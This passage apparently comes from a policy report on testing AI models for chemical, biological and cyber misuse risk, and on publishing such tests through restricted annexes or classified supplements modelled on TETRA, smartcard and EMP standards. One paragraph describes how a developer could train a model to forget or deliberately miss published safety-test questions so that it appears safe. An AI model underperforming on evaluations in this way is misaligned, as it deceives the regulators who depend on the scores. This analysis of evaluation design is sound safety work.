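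The filtering made WMDP publishable but left mostly a test of facts. *SciHazard* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring recall instead of realistic misuse. Amazon's results suggest that this matters, because a developer who looked only at WMDP would have missed most of the improvement in Amazon's new model. The model beat its predecessor by only 2 points on WMDP's biology questions and 3 on chemistry, but by 13 and 14 points on two tests about correcting laboratory protocols.

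DualChem, released in October 2026, tests AI models on chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI, which builds data sets and tests for AI, developed it with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that experts selected and reviewers with doctorates checked. The roughly 30 models that Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still usually answered it. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but accuracy on the questions is only indirect evidence of that because no novice takes part.

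DualChem's questions do not appear to be public. The only example in FedScoop's article is a general question about how to synthesise a protein. Scale's head of policy said that the company holds the data out to prevent contamination. Information hazards might be a second reason, since the research lead pointed out that the same process can make a good material or a bad one. The test is government-backed and its chemistry questions look legitimate, but its developers chose not to publish them.

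### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

Making laboratory work safe takes more planning than filtering questions does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with the kind of work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. In this trial, the one CSIS cites, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

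The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus doesn't cause disease, the bacteria came from a harmless laboratory strain, and the cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The researchers also deliberately separated the tasks, for example by supplying ready-made DNA for the virus task. This let participants practise each type of skill without following a continuous recipe for any organism.

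A trial like this also avoids an answer key. Participants received a goal, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to work out how to reach it. Laboratory instruments then measured whether they had succeeded. A standard could print such goals and measurements without telling anyone how to do the work. Even so, before the results were published, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of releasing them.

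The three middle tasks formed the core sequence, which four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed. The difference is far too small to mean anything. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of people completed with them and 55.3% without. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible.

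The gap between 68.8% for one task and 5.2% for the sequence shows how a single subtask can mislead. The safety measures also made the test easier than the real work. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, and the researchers simplified the DNA task. The low completion rate is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 models couldn't help many novices complete the real work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

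### Whether harmless performance predicts dangerous performance

A published proxy is useful only if models that do better on it also do better on the dangerous task. They may not, either because the subject matter differs or because answering questions is different from doing the work.

*FUSE* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on subject matter from 12 commercial models. Most of its questions concern ordinary science, but 304 are specific to chemical or biological hazards. The models ranked in almost the same order on those 304 questions as on the full set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Scores on the hazardous questions were 3.8 points lower on average and at most 7.3 points lower.

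That correlation probably overstates how well the proxy works. The 304 questions are part of the full set, so the two scores are partly based on the same answers. The models also came out over 41 months, and almost any science test would rank a model from 2026 above GPT-3.5. Regulators would more often need to compare models from the same year. And 265 of the 304 hazardous questions are about chemistry, so the result provides little evidence about biology.

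The evidence on practical work is less encouraging. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models outperformed people with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their strong benchmark results but saw no clear benefit across the laboratory sequence. They suggest that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

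Meta gave four models WMDP's cybersecurity questions and two practical tests. One was Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. The other used ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. In that test, a model that failed a step received the solution and could try the next step.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity questions | Cybench puzzles solved | Average share of steps completed on practice machines |
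| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

Of the four models, the one with the highest knowledge score solved the fewest puzzles, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. The two models with the higher knowledge scores got further on the practice machines, although none of the four took over any of them. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and their puzzle results differ only slightly. But someone could use these data to defend opposite conclusions about which model is better at hacking, depending on the proxy they chose. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that Amazon's new model scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge than its predecessor but did not solve more hacking puzzles.

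CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned NIST that people easily treat success on one task as a proxy for more than it shows. The risk would be greater in a standard, because a regulator may cite the score without its qualifications.

### Validating a proxy

The most direct way to validate a proxy is to give many models both tests and see how well the harmless score predicts the dangerous one. Suppose someone did this with the yeast and weapons versions of the 300-question test, and found that the weapons score was usually 4 points lower, with 19 models in 20 falling within 10 points of this prediction. A model that scored 52% on the yeast version would have a predicted weapons score of 48%, and could plausibly reach 58%. To rule out a weapons score of 60%, the standard would have to require less than 54% on the yeast version. If the predictions were accurate only to within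 25 points, the limit would fall to 39%, and the test would clear very few capable models.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests cheaper checks. Scientists and national security experts can judge whether the two tasks need the same abilities. Testers can write down their assumptions, use several harmless tasks instead of one, and compare expert grades for written answers with results from uplift studies. But expert judgement has limits. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, a group of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with AI models would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share.

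Validating a harmless proxy more thoroughly requires doing more of the dangerous work it replaces. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried that NIST's guidance could lead to additional hazardous biology experiments if developers felt pressure to prove that their tests had found a real danger. A standard that demanded proof of validity from every developer would add to that pressure. It would be safer for one authorised laboratory to validate a proxy for all of them.

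The validation data could be sensitive even if it contained only test scores. To check the proxy question by question, the laboratory would pair each harmless question with the dangerous one it replaces. A question about a failed yeast culture reveals nothing about weapons by itself, but the pairing shows which ordinary laboratory problem resembles an obstacle to making a weapon. Publishing only the harmless questions that best predicted dangerous performance would reveal some of the same information. The laboratory could more safely publish the overall relationship (4 points lower, give or take 10) and keep the pairs private, but readers would then have to trust its figures.

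The relationship also depends on how developers train their models. Krishna and colleagues describe WMDP as a tool for developing "unlearning", which means training a model to lose selected knowledge. If a developer removed knowledge about weapons and left the rest of biology alone, the yeast score would stay high and overstate the danger. The score could also understate the danger, which is worse, if someone fine-tuned a model on weapons-related material without improving its answers about yeast. A validated proxy is therefore safest to use on models whose training resembles that of the models in the validation study.

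### Where substitution stops

Meta divides its chemical and biological tests into three categories. Public tests include WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench. Private dual-use tests cover capabilities that have legitimate uses but are relevant to harmful agents. Private high-risk tests cover work that leads directly to such agents, or to "intentional proxies of those agents". Two of Meta's own high-risk tests have "proxy" in their names.

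So Meta keeps its closest substitutes private along with the dangerous tasks. The report gives no detailed reason, but a plausible one is that the answers would reveal too much. If a harmless agent is a good substitute because making it takes almost the same steps as making the dangerous one, then an expert could take a full answer about the harmless agent and supply the few differences. Using a closer substitute therefore makes the score more informative but also makes the answer key riskier to publish.

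A committee can partly avoid this by printing a goal without a solution, as in the laboratory trial, or by testing separate skills that don't add up to a recipe. Question sets, however, need answers. SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests, uses questions that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could become weapons. A standard could print the general biology questions but certainly not the troubleshooting ones.

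The harder cases are questions that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous, such as those a legitimate virologist might ask. These can reveal more about a model than anything in the public tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares the main biology tests and rates the Virology Capabilities Test, which Meta puts in its private dual-use category, as substantially more informative. A committee that published only what everyone agreed was harmless would probably leave out such questions.

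### How a printed proxy wears out

Even a well-chosen proxy loses value once most models can pass it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker candidates. The paper found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Recent progress shows up mainly in the difficult tasks, which researchers believe are more relevant to real risks. A committee would be most reluctant to print those tasks, so replacing old questions with harder ones gradually moves a public test towards material the committee can't publish.

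Contamination can spoil a published test sooner. When outside experts prepared 120 biology prompts for Amazon's model, they excluded any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Contamination normally raises a score, but a developer that wants to show its model is safe would prefer a low one. If the questions and answers were published, the developer could train the model to forget those particular facts, or to answer the questions wrongly, while leaving related knowledge intact. A tester would have to ask new questions on the same subjects to notice.

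Templates can slow this down. For one of its private hacking tests, Meta wrote 12 basic challenges and a way to vary the memory layout of each, so each template produces many different tasks. A standard could print a similar generator for harmless laboratory problems, and testers could generate new ones for each test. The templates would still end up in training data, and models might learn the patterns behind them. That would be fine if learning those patterns meant learning the skill being tested, but with only 12 templates, a model could learn a separate trick for each one instead.

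An ageing proxy may still be good enough for the quick comparison with an older model that the Frontier Model Forum puts first. Meta reasoned from such a comparison when it released its coding model, which generally scored no higher than three models that anyone could already download. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends the method for developers with limited resources, but its example is odd. In it, laboratory studies found "sufficient uplift" from the older model, and a developer calls a new one manageable because it scores lower on troubleshooting questions. A lower score would be reassuring only if the studies had found *too little* help from the older model. Otherwise, the new model might be slightly worse and still be good enough for an attacker. And if the older model is simply one already in use, each release can raise the capability level that developers use to judge the next.

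## Public standards with restricted annexes

If a committee can't safely publish its most informative test questions, it can put them in a restricted annex and publish the rest of the test. A custodian keeps the annex and releases it only to approved readers, who sign a contract. A classified supplement relies on government secrecy law instead. The makers of smartcards and police radios have used versions of this arrangement for decades, with mixed results.

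### From application to leak

TETRA, a radio system for police, ambulance and other emergency services, has some of the most detailed public rules for restricted material. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published the TETRA standard but kept its encryption algorithms confidential. ETSI's *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2018) sets out who could obtain one of them, TEA2. The data for checking a design against TEA2 were also confidential, but anyone could ask for a set of sample inputs and outputs.

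ETSI's technical committee set the conditions for access, and a custodian applied them. An organisation requested the specification by writing to the custodian, who checked whether it qualified and sent it two copies of a confidentiality agreement. Once both sides had signed, the custodian sent the specification and entered the recipient in a register.

A standard based on the dangerous version of the 300-question test could use the same procedure. The restricted annex would contain the detailed threat model, the questions and the rubrics. The public text would still include the safer parts, such as the human baseline, the scoring rule and the threshold. It would also have to identify the current version of the annex, name the custodian, and explain who may apply for access and how to appeal a refusal.

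The custodian needs secure storage and enough expertise to judge applicants, which the secretariat of a standards committee is unlikely to have. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could sometimes share private datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum itself. But the Forum would then hold the tests for its own members' products, so an organisation that doesn't build or sell models would be a safer choice.

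The TEA2 rules restricted readers by role and country. Manufacturers had to be genuine makers of TETRA equipment. The main users had to be public safety or military organisations, normally in the EU or Schengen area, a candidate country, a country with a bilateral agreement with the EU, or one that bordered only eligible countries. Repair firms needed a licensed manufacturer to nominate them, and lost their licence if the manufacturer withdrew the nomination. The custodian could make exceptions, but had to give the committee its reasons. For an AI test, the custodian would presumably approve named people as well as organisations, after checking their background, need for the material and computer security.

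A register shows who has a copy but not what they do with it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, therefore distinguishes between distributing information and providing access to it. A company can no longer control how a document is used once it distributes it, but the document stays under its control if it only provides access. For the most sensitive chip designs, outsiders usually have to read the material on the developer's premises. A custodian could likewise send out the detailed threat model but show the rubrics only on its own machines, which would log every page a reader opened.

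The annex also needs a faster revision process than the public text. Europe's national certification authorities endorsed the current version of ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* in March 2025, but the final version is dated 16 December on ENISA's website. In between, the European Commission had to amend a regulation. If the public text specifies the topics and difficulty of the questions, the custodian can replace questions that are no longer useful and issue a new version of the annex without a new ballot.

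After a leak, the custodian would withdraw the leaked version, warn the authorities and the other readers, and issue new questions. Small differences between readers' copies would help to trace the source. The custodian could also revoke a reader's licence, as the TEA2 rules allowed, but anyone who had read the leaked rubrics would still know what they contained. Material that will still be dangerous in ten years may not belong in an annex that dozens of organisations hold.

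### What standards bodies allow, and what members vote on

In an ISO or IEC standard, an annex is part of the document, so everyone who buys the standard gets it. If a committee moves the dangerous material to a separate document that users need for compliance, the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' drafting rules, require that document to be publicly available too, either free or on reasonable terms to any buyer. CEN and CENELEC use a modified version of these rules. A committee may mention a confidential document as background, but then a developer could comply with the standard without running the test it describes.

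A restricted annex that laboratories must use would therefore seem to need an exception to the rules at ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC, or a change to them. ETSI was more flexible, since it managed a confidential specification alongside a public standard for many years.

Smartcard certification avoids the problem by keeping confidential attack descriptions out of the ISO standard. Smartcards are evaluated under the Common Criteria, which are published as ISO/IEC 15408 and which anyone can read. The attack descriptions belong to the certification schemes that apply the standard, so national bodies can vote on ISO/IEC 15408 without seeing them.

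A committee writing an AI test could do something similar and vote only on the public text and a description of the annex. The description might require 300 questions in ten topics, with two experts to check each answer. Most members would then have to trust the custodian to meet those requirements. Alternatively, each national body could nominate a vetted reader to read the annex and report whether it was adequate. This would give members better evidence but would be hard to arrange in a committee that includes both the United States and China. If the custodian refused one country's reader, that country would have to vote without its own assessment of the annex.

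A member that can't read the annex also can't object to anything specific in it. A bad annex might therefore pass because the people who would have opposed it never saw it. The committee could at least record that its vote covered only the public text, so that regulators didn't mistake it for international approval of the questions. (Regulators would have a further difficulty, because courts may refuse to enforce requirements that the public can't read.)

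### Smartcards

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory tries to break into a smartcard chip, such as the one in a bank card, and a certification body reviews the results. ENISA publishes the scale for rating attacks and a general outline of each type of attack, but refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and reference ratings. ENISA's public text doesn't specify who may receive this material, but the public text of an AI standard would have to.

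JHAS, the group that develops the methods, includes certification bodies, laboratories, chip developers and users, according to *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, a page from Eurosmart, the industry association that runs the group. The full catalogue of attacks is largely restricted to these members. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smartcard research conference, explain that such catalogues make evaluations more consistent. If every laboratory chose its own attacks, a chip might pass in one country and fail in another.

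The public scale has two phases. In the identification phase, someone devises an attack and shows that it works. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker repeats it on another chip, following a script from the first. The laboratory gives points in both phases for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, the number of chips needed and equipment. There's a sixth factor, special test samples from the developer, which counts only in the first phase. Here is an invented attack that doesn't use any:

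| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents: 2 | Nothing beyond the script: 0 |
| Chips needed | 20: 1 | 5: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

The two totals add up to 24 points. If no other attack is easier, the chip resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, which covers 21 to 24 points. The "moderate" level runs from 25 to 30, and "high" starts at 31. If repeating the attack took eight days instead of six, the time score in the second phase would rise from 4 to 6, the total would become 26, and the chip would reach the moderate level. Moderate is the lower of the two levels in CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including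 secure elements* (2026), so the two extra days could determine whether the chip qualifies.

Laboratories often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full. The developer can challenge the estimate, and the certification body decides if the developer and laboratory can't agree. Outsiders know the scale and can see what level a certified chip reached. They normally don't see the laboratory's report, so they can't check the individual scores or learn which attacks the laboratory tried.

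Outsiders can still learn how the method works. In *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, Schröder presented, on behalf of JHAS, sample ratings based on theoretical chip designs with publicly known defences. An AI standard could do the same with the yeast version of the 300-question test, printing some questions, a model's answers and the marks they should receive. Laboratories could then check that they applied the scoring rule correctly before seeing anything dangerous.

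The scale also shows how much of a chip's rating depends on secrecy. An attack gets 6 points in the identification phase if it requires "critical" design information, which the developer restricts to staff who need it. If that information became public, the attack would lose those points, and a chip with 31 points would drop to 25, from high to moderate, with no change to the chip itself. A restricted AI test could include a similar statement of which conclusions would still hold after a leak.

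The comparison has limits. Card issuers normally replace a generation of cards within three to five years, according to ENISA, whereas a route to a biological weapon doesn't expire. A scale for rating hardware attacks also may not suit other kinds of attack. In slides for its own attack experts, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and software, questions whether the privileges an attacker needs should count towards the rating of a software attack.

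Such a scheme can also be run without secrecy. In December 2025, another chip certification programme, PSA Certified (2025), published a document with a rating table and a chapter on attack methods. A committee that wants to restrict an annex should at least explain why an outline like ENISA's or a public document like this one wouldn't be enough.

### The secret radio algorithms

TETRA's confidentiality agreements kept its algorithms secret for much longer than was justified. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a presentation by the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, describes the system as "Public standard, secret crypto". Manufacturers had to protect the algorithms in hardware or in software that resisted extraction. Midnight Blue's researchers still recovered them from a commercial radio and reported five vulnerabilities in the summer of 2023.

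The worst algorithm weakness was in TEA1, which reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. ETSI attributed the limited strength to export controls, so the designers presumably knew about it, but many organisations that relied on the radios did not.

Dark Reading, a trade publication, reported that ETSI at first disputed the claims of vulnerabilities. But in October 2023 its technical committee agreed by full consensus to publish all the algorithms that encrypt TETRA's radio signals. ETSI (2023) announced the decision the following month, along with the committee chair's invitation to academics to review the algorithms. An ETSI spokesperson told Critical Comms that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but governments now widely relied on public ones.

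The access rules help explain why outsiders took so long to find the problems. The TEA2 rules had seven types of licence, covering manufacturers, suppliers, repairers, users and firms that destroyed old equipment. None was for independent researchers, who could have gained access only if the custodian made an exception. Most approved readers were building, selling or using the radios and had little reason to publish criticism of them.

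Publishing TETRA's encryption algorithms was a good solution because a sound algorithm doesn't need to be secret. ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* says that the strength of good encryption comes from the length and randomness of the key. The committee also said that longer keys and changes to the standard had dealt with all the vulnerabilities. Nobody can make an answer key about weapons safe to publish in this way. A committee with a restricted annex would need independent critics among its approved readers from the start, with the right to publish findings such as "12 of the 300 answers are wrong" without quoting the answers.

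### Two cases from biology

In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The groups had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The US government would try to arrange access for people who needed the details to protect public health.

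No system existed for sharing the details only with selected recipients. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants favoured full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no quick way to settle who would hold the details and who would receive them. In the United States, export controls and freedom-of-information law also complicated restricted sharing. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised papers and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

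A working system for selective sharing might not have changed the outcome, because some participants thought the information was useful enough for surveillance and research to justify publication anyway. But without such a system, selective sharing was not a practical option. A standards committee would face the same problem if it discovered during drafting that some of its test questions were hazardous and only then began to look for a custodian for them.

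In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, and accepted that the most sensitive data and code would be available only on application. The researchers had used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins, on a computer. They found that the software synthetic DNA companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences missed many of the redesigned versions. The software's makers then improved it. The published paper describes both the problem and the improvement.

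The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss non-profit, controls access to the material. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, checks who applicants are and what they want to do, and has them sign agreements on use. The arrangement also covers what happens if the material stops being hazardous or if IBBIS can no longer look after it. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

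This settles most of the practical questions left open in 2012, at least for one paper. A standard would demand more of a custodian. Companies might need access by a legal deadline, the test questions would keep changing, and a refusal could keep a laboratory out of the market. A custodian that depended on one developer's money would also struggle to convince that developer's competitors that it treated applicants equally.

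### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners released in 2025, resembles a restricted annex, although it isn't attached to a standard. It has 322 questions about problems in practical virology, many with images. SecureBio shares the full set only with selected AI developers and researchers. The public paper explains how experts wrote and reviewed the questions and how the scoring works. A model gets a point only if it picks all the correct statements from a list and none of the wrong ones.

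Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Using the same formula as for the 300-question test, a reader can calculate a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points for o3's score, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 49%. Chance in the selection of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the model's lead. Readers can also compare models if the testers used the same questions and similar elicitation.

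Readers without access to the restricted annex can't tell whether the experts did badly because the questions were hard or because some of the answer keys were wrong. They also can't tell whether the questions cover the obstacles that matter most to an attacker. An approved developer can check both, which is an advantage over keeping the test entirely secret. But the developer could train its model on the questions, even by accident. A standard could let developers inspect an old version of the annex and reserve the current one for independent laboratories.

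### Who gets in

Smartcard certification shows how access can favour established countries and companies. AIST's *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発*, 2010 slides from a Japanese research institute, described chip security evaluation as a European monopoly and said European control of the criteria had created a large barrier for Japanese companies. Newcomers could catch up, but they needed help from established participants. Japan set up its own industry group, which worked with JHAS. Its certification body also trained at European laboratories, according to IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]*.

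Technical requirements can exclude laboratories even when nobody intends them to. Under ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of smart cards and similar devices* (2023), a laboratory must own most of the tools it needs for the attacks, and its evaluators must in principle be able to develop new ones. Some of these tools cost more than €200,000. The requirements make sense, because an incompetent laboratory could certify weak chips. An AI custodian would similarly want laboratories with virologists, secure rooms and a lot of computing power, which the largest developers and a few governments already have. A trustworthy university in a poorer country might not qualify.

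Excluding readers by nationality is harder to justify to an international committee, but some governments would probably insist on it for tests related to biological weapons. Countries that can't read the annex have little reason to accept results from the test it describes, and may write a rival test.

Admitting more readers makes the system fairer and exposes more mistakes, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year and a 5% chance of noticing any particular wrong answer, and that these chances are independent. With 10 organisations, the annual risk of a leak is about 10%, and the chance that someone notices the wrong answer is 40%. With 40 organisations, the risk of a leak rises to 33% and the chance of noticing the wrong answer to 87%. The committee could do better by paying its readers to look for errors.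 If that raised each reader's chance of noticing the wrong answer to 20%, ten readers would have an 89% chance of catching it, and the risk of a leak would still be about 10%.

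## Public standards with classified supplements

A government can classify a dangerous test if it doesn't want even ten organisations to hold it under contract. Secrecy law then protects the details that the public standard leaves out, and a government agency takes over from the custodian. Armed forces have written standards this way for decades. The US government also tests AI models in classified facilities, but no public standard refers to those tests yet.

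### What secrecy law changes

Readers of a restricted annex sign a contract, but readers of a classified document in the United States need a security clearance and a job that requires the information. The government investigates a person's background before granting a clearance. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so much of an AI developer's research staff may not qualify. The government must also approve the building and the computers where a company keeps the document.

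Someone who leaks an annex covered by a confidentiality agreement can lose access to it and face a lawsuit. Leaking classified defence information can lead to ten years in prison, and the maximum for nuclear weapons information is life if the person meant to injure the United States or help another country. Prison terms don't prevent every leak, but they deter people more than a confidentiality agreement does.

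The standards committee also loses control of the classified material. ETSI's committee was able to decide in 2023 to publish the TETRA algorithms, but only the government can declassify a supplement. An agency can rewrite the supplement without a ballot or deny a reader access without explanation. A cleared scientist who found 12 wrong answers in the 300-question test might need permission to say so in public.

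A classified supplement lets the test draw on knowledge that an ordinary custodian couldn't obtain. Most people who know in detail how nuclear weapons work already have clearances, and they can't discuss the subject with anyone who lacks one. A supplement may therefore be the only lawful way to test AI models realistically on nuclear weapons.

### A secret threat with a public test

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a very large area. Engineers protect important equipment by putting it in a metal enclosure and fitting filters and surge arresters to every cable that enters it.

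The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* (1998) sets public requirements for protecting fixed military communications sites against electromagnetic pulse. A separate document, MIL-STD-2169, describes the pulse that these sites must survive and is classified Secret. To see it, a contractor needs the endorsement of the defence office responsible for the contract.

A laboratory can still carry out the main tests using the public text. To test the protection on a commercial power line, it injects a pulse of 2,500 amperes outside the enclosure. The pulse must reach its peak within about 20 nanoseconds and stay above half its peak for 500 to 550 nanoseconds. No more than 10 amperes may get through the protection. People who had read the classified description presumably chose these figures so that laboratories could run the test without it.

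The public text also takes precedence if it conflicts with a document it cites. This gives contractors certainty, but the printed figures could become too lenient if the military later revised its secret description of the threat. If equipment fails during a test, the government authority that operates the site decides whether the failure would have ruined the mission.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-464C*, a standard for military systems such as aircraft that was replaced by a new edition in December 2020, leaves more to the classified document. It gives the lightning currents that a system must withstand, which peak at about 200,000 amperes. It also requires the system to keep working through a nuclear pulse, but refers readers to MIL-STD-2169 for a description of the pulse. A laboratory without access to MIL-STD-2169 could therefore test for lightning but not for the nuclear pulse.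 An AI standard that required a model to "pass the classified biological test" would have the same limitation.

Even cleared contractors don't automatically receive all of a classified supplement. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-235-1B*, part of a handbook on electromagnetic environments, tells the releasing office to check which data a contract requires, send only the applicable portions of the classified parts, and record every release. Figures in the public part may be enough for companies that are only preparing a bid. An AI testing agency could likewise send the evaluators of a chemistry model the chemical questions and withhold the biological ones.

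### The civilian pulse

Civilian laboratories have a public alternative. IEC (2025) defines a standard pulse in the second edition of IEC 61000-2-9, which national committees approved by vote. Anyone can buy the document and use the pulse to choose test conditions. In the first edition, from 1996, the formula for the fast part of the pulse was

*E*(*t*) = 65,000 × (e^(−40,000,000*t*) − e^(−600,000,000*t*)) volts per metre,

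where *t* is the time in seconds. The field reaches 50,000 volts per metre after about 5 nanoseconds and falls below half of that after about 24. The new edition still uses a standard pulse with this peak. A companion standard, IEC 61000-4-25, adds test levels, procedures and pass criteria, which IEC (2012) describes as a "common and reproducible basis" for evaluating equipment.

The standard pulse is a single curve that IEC fitted to three typical cases, although the real pulse varies with the height of the explosion and the observer's position on the ground. The curve doesn't describe any particular weapon, so a military planner can't use it to find out what a specific weapon would do to a specific site. An accurate answer might reveal how a weapon works or what intelligence agencies know about another country's arsenal, which is probably why the military's description is secret.

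Civilian engineers don't need that precision because the same protection works against many different pulses. CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, explains in its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) that a well-designed barrier keeps equipment safe from widely varying fields. It recommends IEC standards and at least 30 decibels of shielding for organisations that can tolerate a few minutes of disruption, and military standards and at least 80 decibels for those that can tolerate only seconds, such as nuclear command posts.

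Each 20 decibels reduces the field by a factor of ten. If the shielding works equally well at all frequencies, which is a simplification, the fields inside are roughly as follows:

| Field outside | Inside 30 dB of shielding | Inside 36 dB | Inside 80 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 V/m, the IEC peak | 1,600 V/m | 800 V/m | 5 V/m |
| 100,000 V/m | 3,200 V/m | 1,600 V/m | 10 V/m |

If a real weapon produced twice the IEC peak, an engineer could keep equipment as well protected as before by adding 6 decibels of shielding, without learning what the weapon was. CISA estimates that 30-decibel protection costs far less than 1% of the price of many systems. Even the military level is expected to add only 1% to 5% if designers include it from the start.

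The public also has some reason to believe the civilian standards are realistic. George Baker, one of the guidance's two principal authors, had led the military programme that developed both the public hardening standard and a version of the classified threat description. The other, William Radasky, had chaired the IEC subcommittee that writes the civilian standards. Baker could recommend the IEC standards for suitable sites without revealing how their pulse differed from the classified one. Readers have to trust his judgement, but it is better informed than theirs.

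AI tests are harder to replace in this way. A stronger pulse mostly requires more of the same protection, but a model that can't answer questions on nine topics may be dangerously good at a tenth. A safety margin on a public test wouldn't help if the test left that topic out. A weapons-related answer key could also help attackers directly, whereas they gain little from the formula for a pulse because they would need a nuclear weapon to produce one.

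But an AI standard could likewise use classified knowledge to set a public test limit. In the earlier example of a validated proxy, a model had to score below 54% on the yeast questions to rule out a score of 60% on the weapons version. A government laboratory could validate the yeast questions against a classified weapons test and let the committee publish only the resulting 54% limit. Any laboratory could then run the yeast test. The government laboratory would have to recheck the limit as training methods changed.

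### Nuclear plants and airport scanners

US nuclear power plants must be able to stop the attackers described in an official "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule covers well-trained, armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Protected guidance gives more specific details. For sabotage of a power plant, these are mostly "Safeguards Information", a legal category separate from classified information. Readers need a background check and a work-related reason to see it, and disclosing it can be a crime, so the arrangement falls somewhere between a restricted annex and a classified supplement.

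The commission tests plants with mock attacks, normally at least once every three years. It publishes general results, while each plant's security managers learn exactly what went wrong and have to correct it. They can do this because they're allowed to read the same protected guidance as the testers.

Outsiders can't judge whether the secret part of the threat is demanding enough. In 2006, congressional auditors with access to it reported that the commission's procedure had created the appearance of industry influence over the threat assessment. They published this criticism without revealing the protected details. An AI supplement would need reviewers with similar access and independence, especially if the developers being tested helped write it.

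Airport explosives detection combines public measuring methods with secret requirements. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a method for estimating the smallest trace of a substance that a detector can reliably find. Any competent laboratory can use it to compare detectors. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does not publish the amounts that airport equipment must detect, because a smuggler could then try to carry slightly less.

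In an AI capability test, the threshold is among the safer parts to publish, because secret questions would make it hard for a dishonest developer to train a model to score just below it. So a committee shouldn't copy the airport arrangement of publishing the test and keeping the threshold secret.

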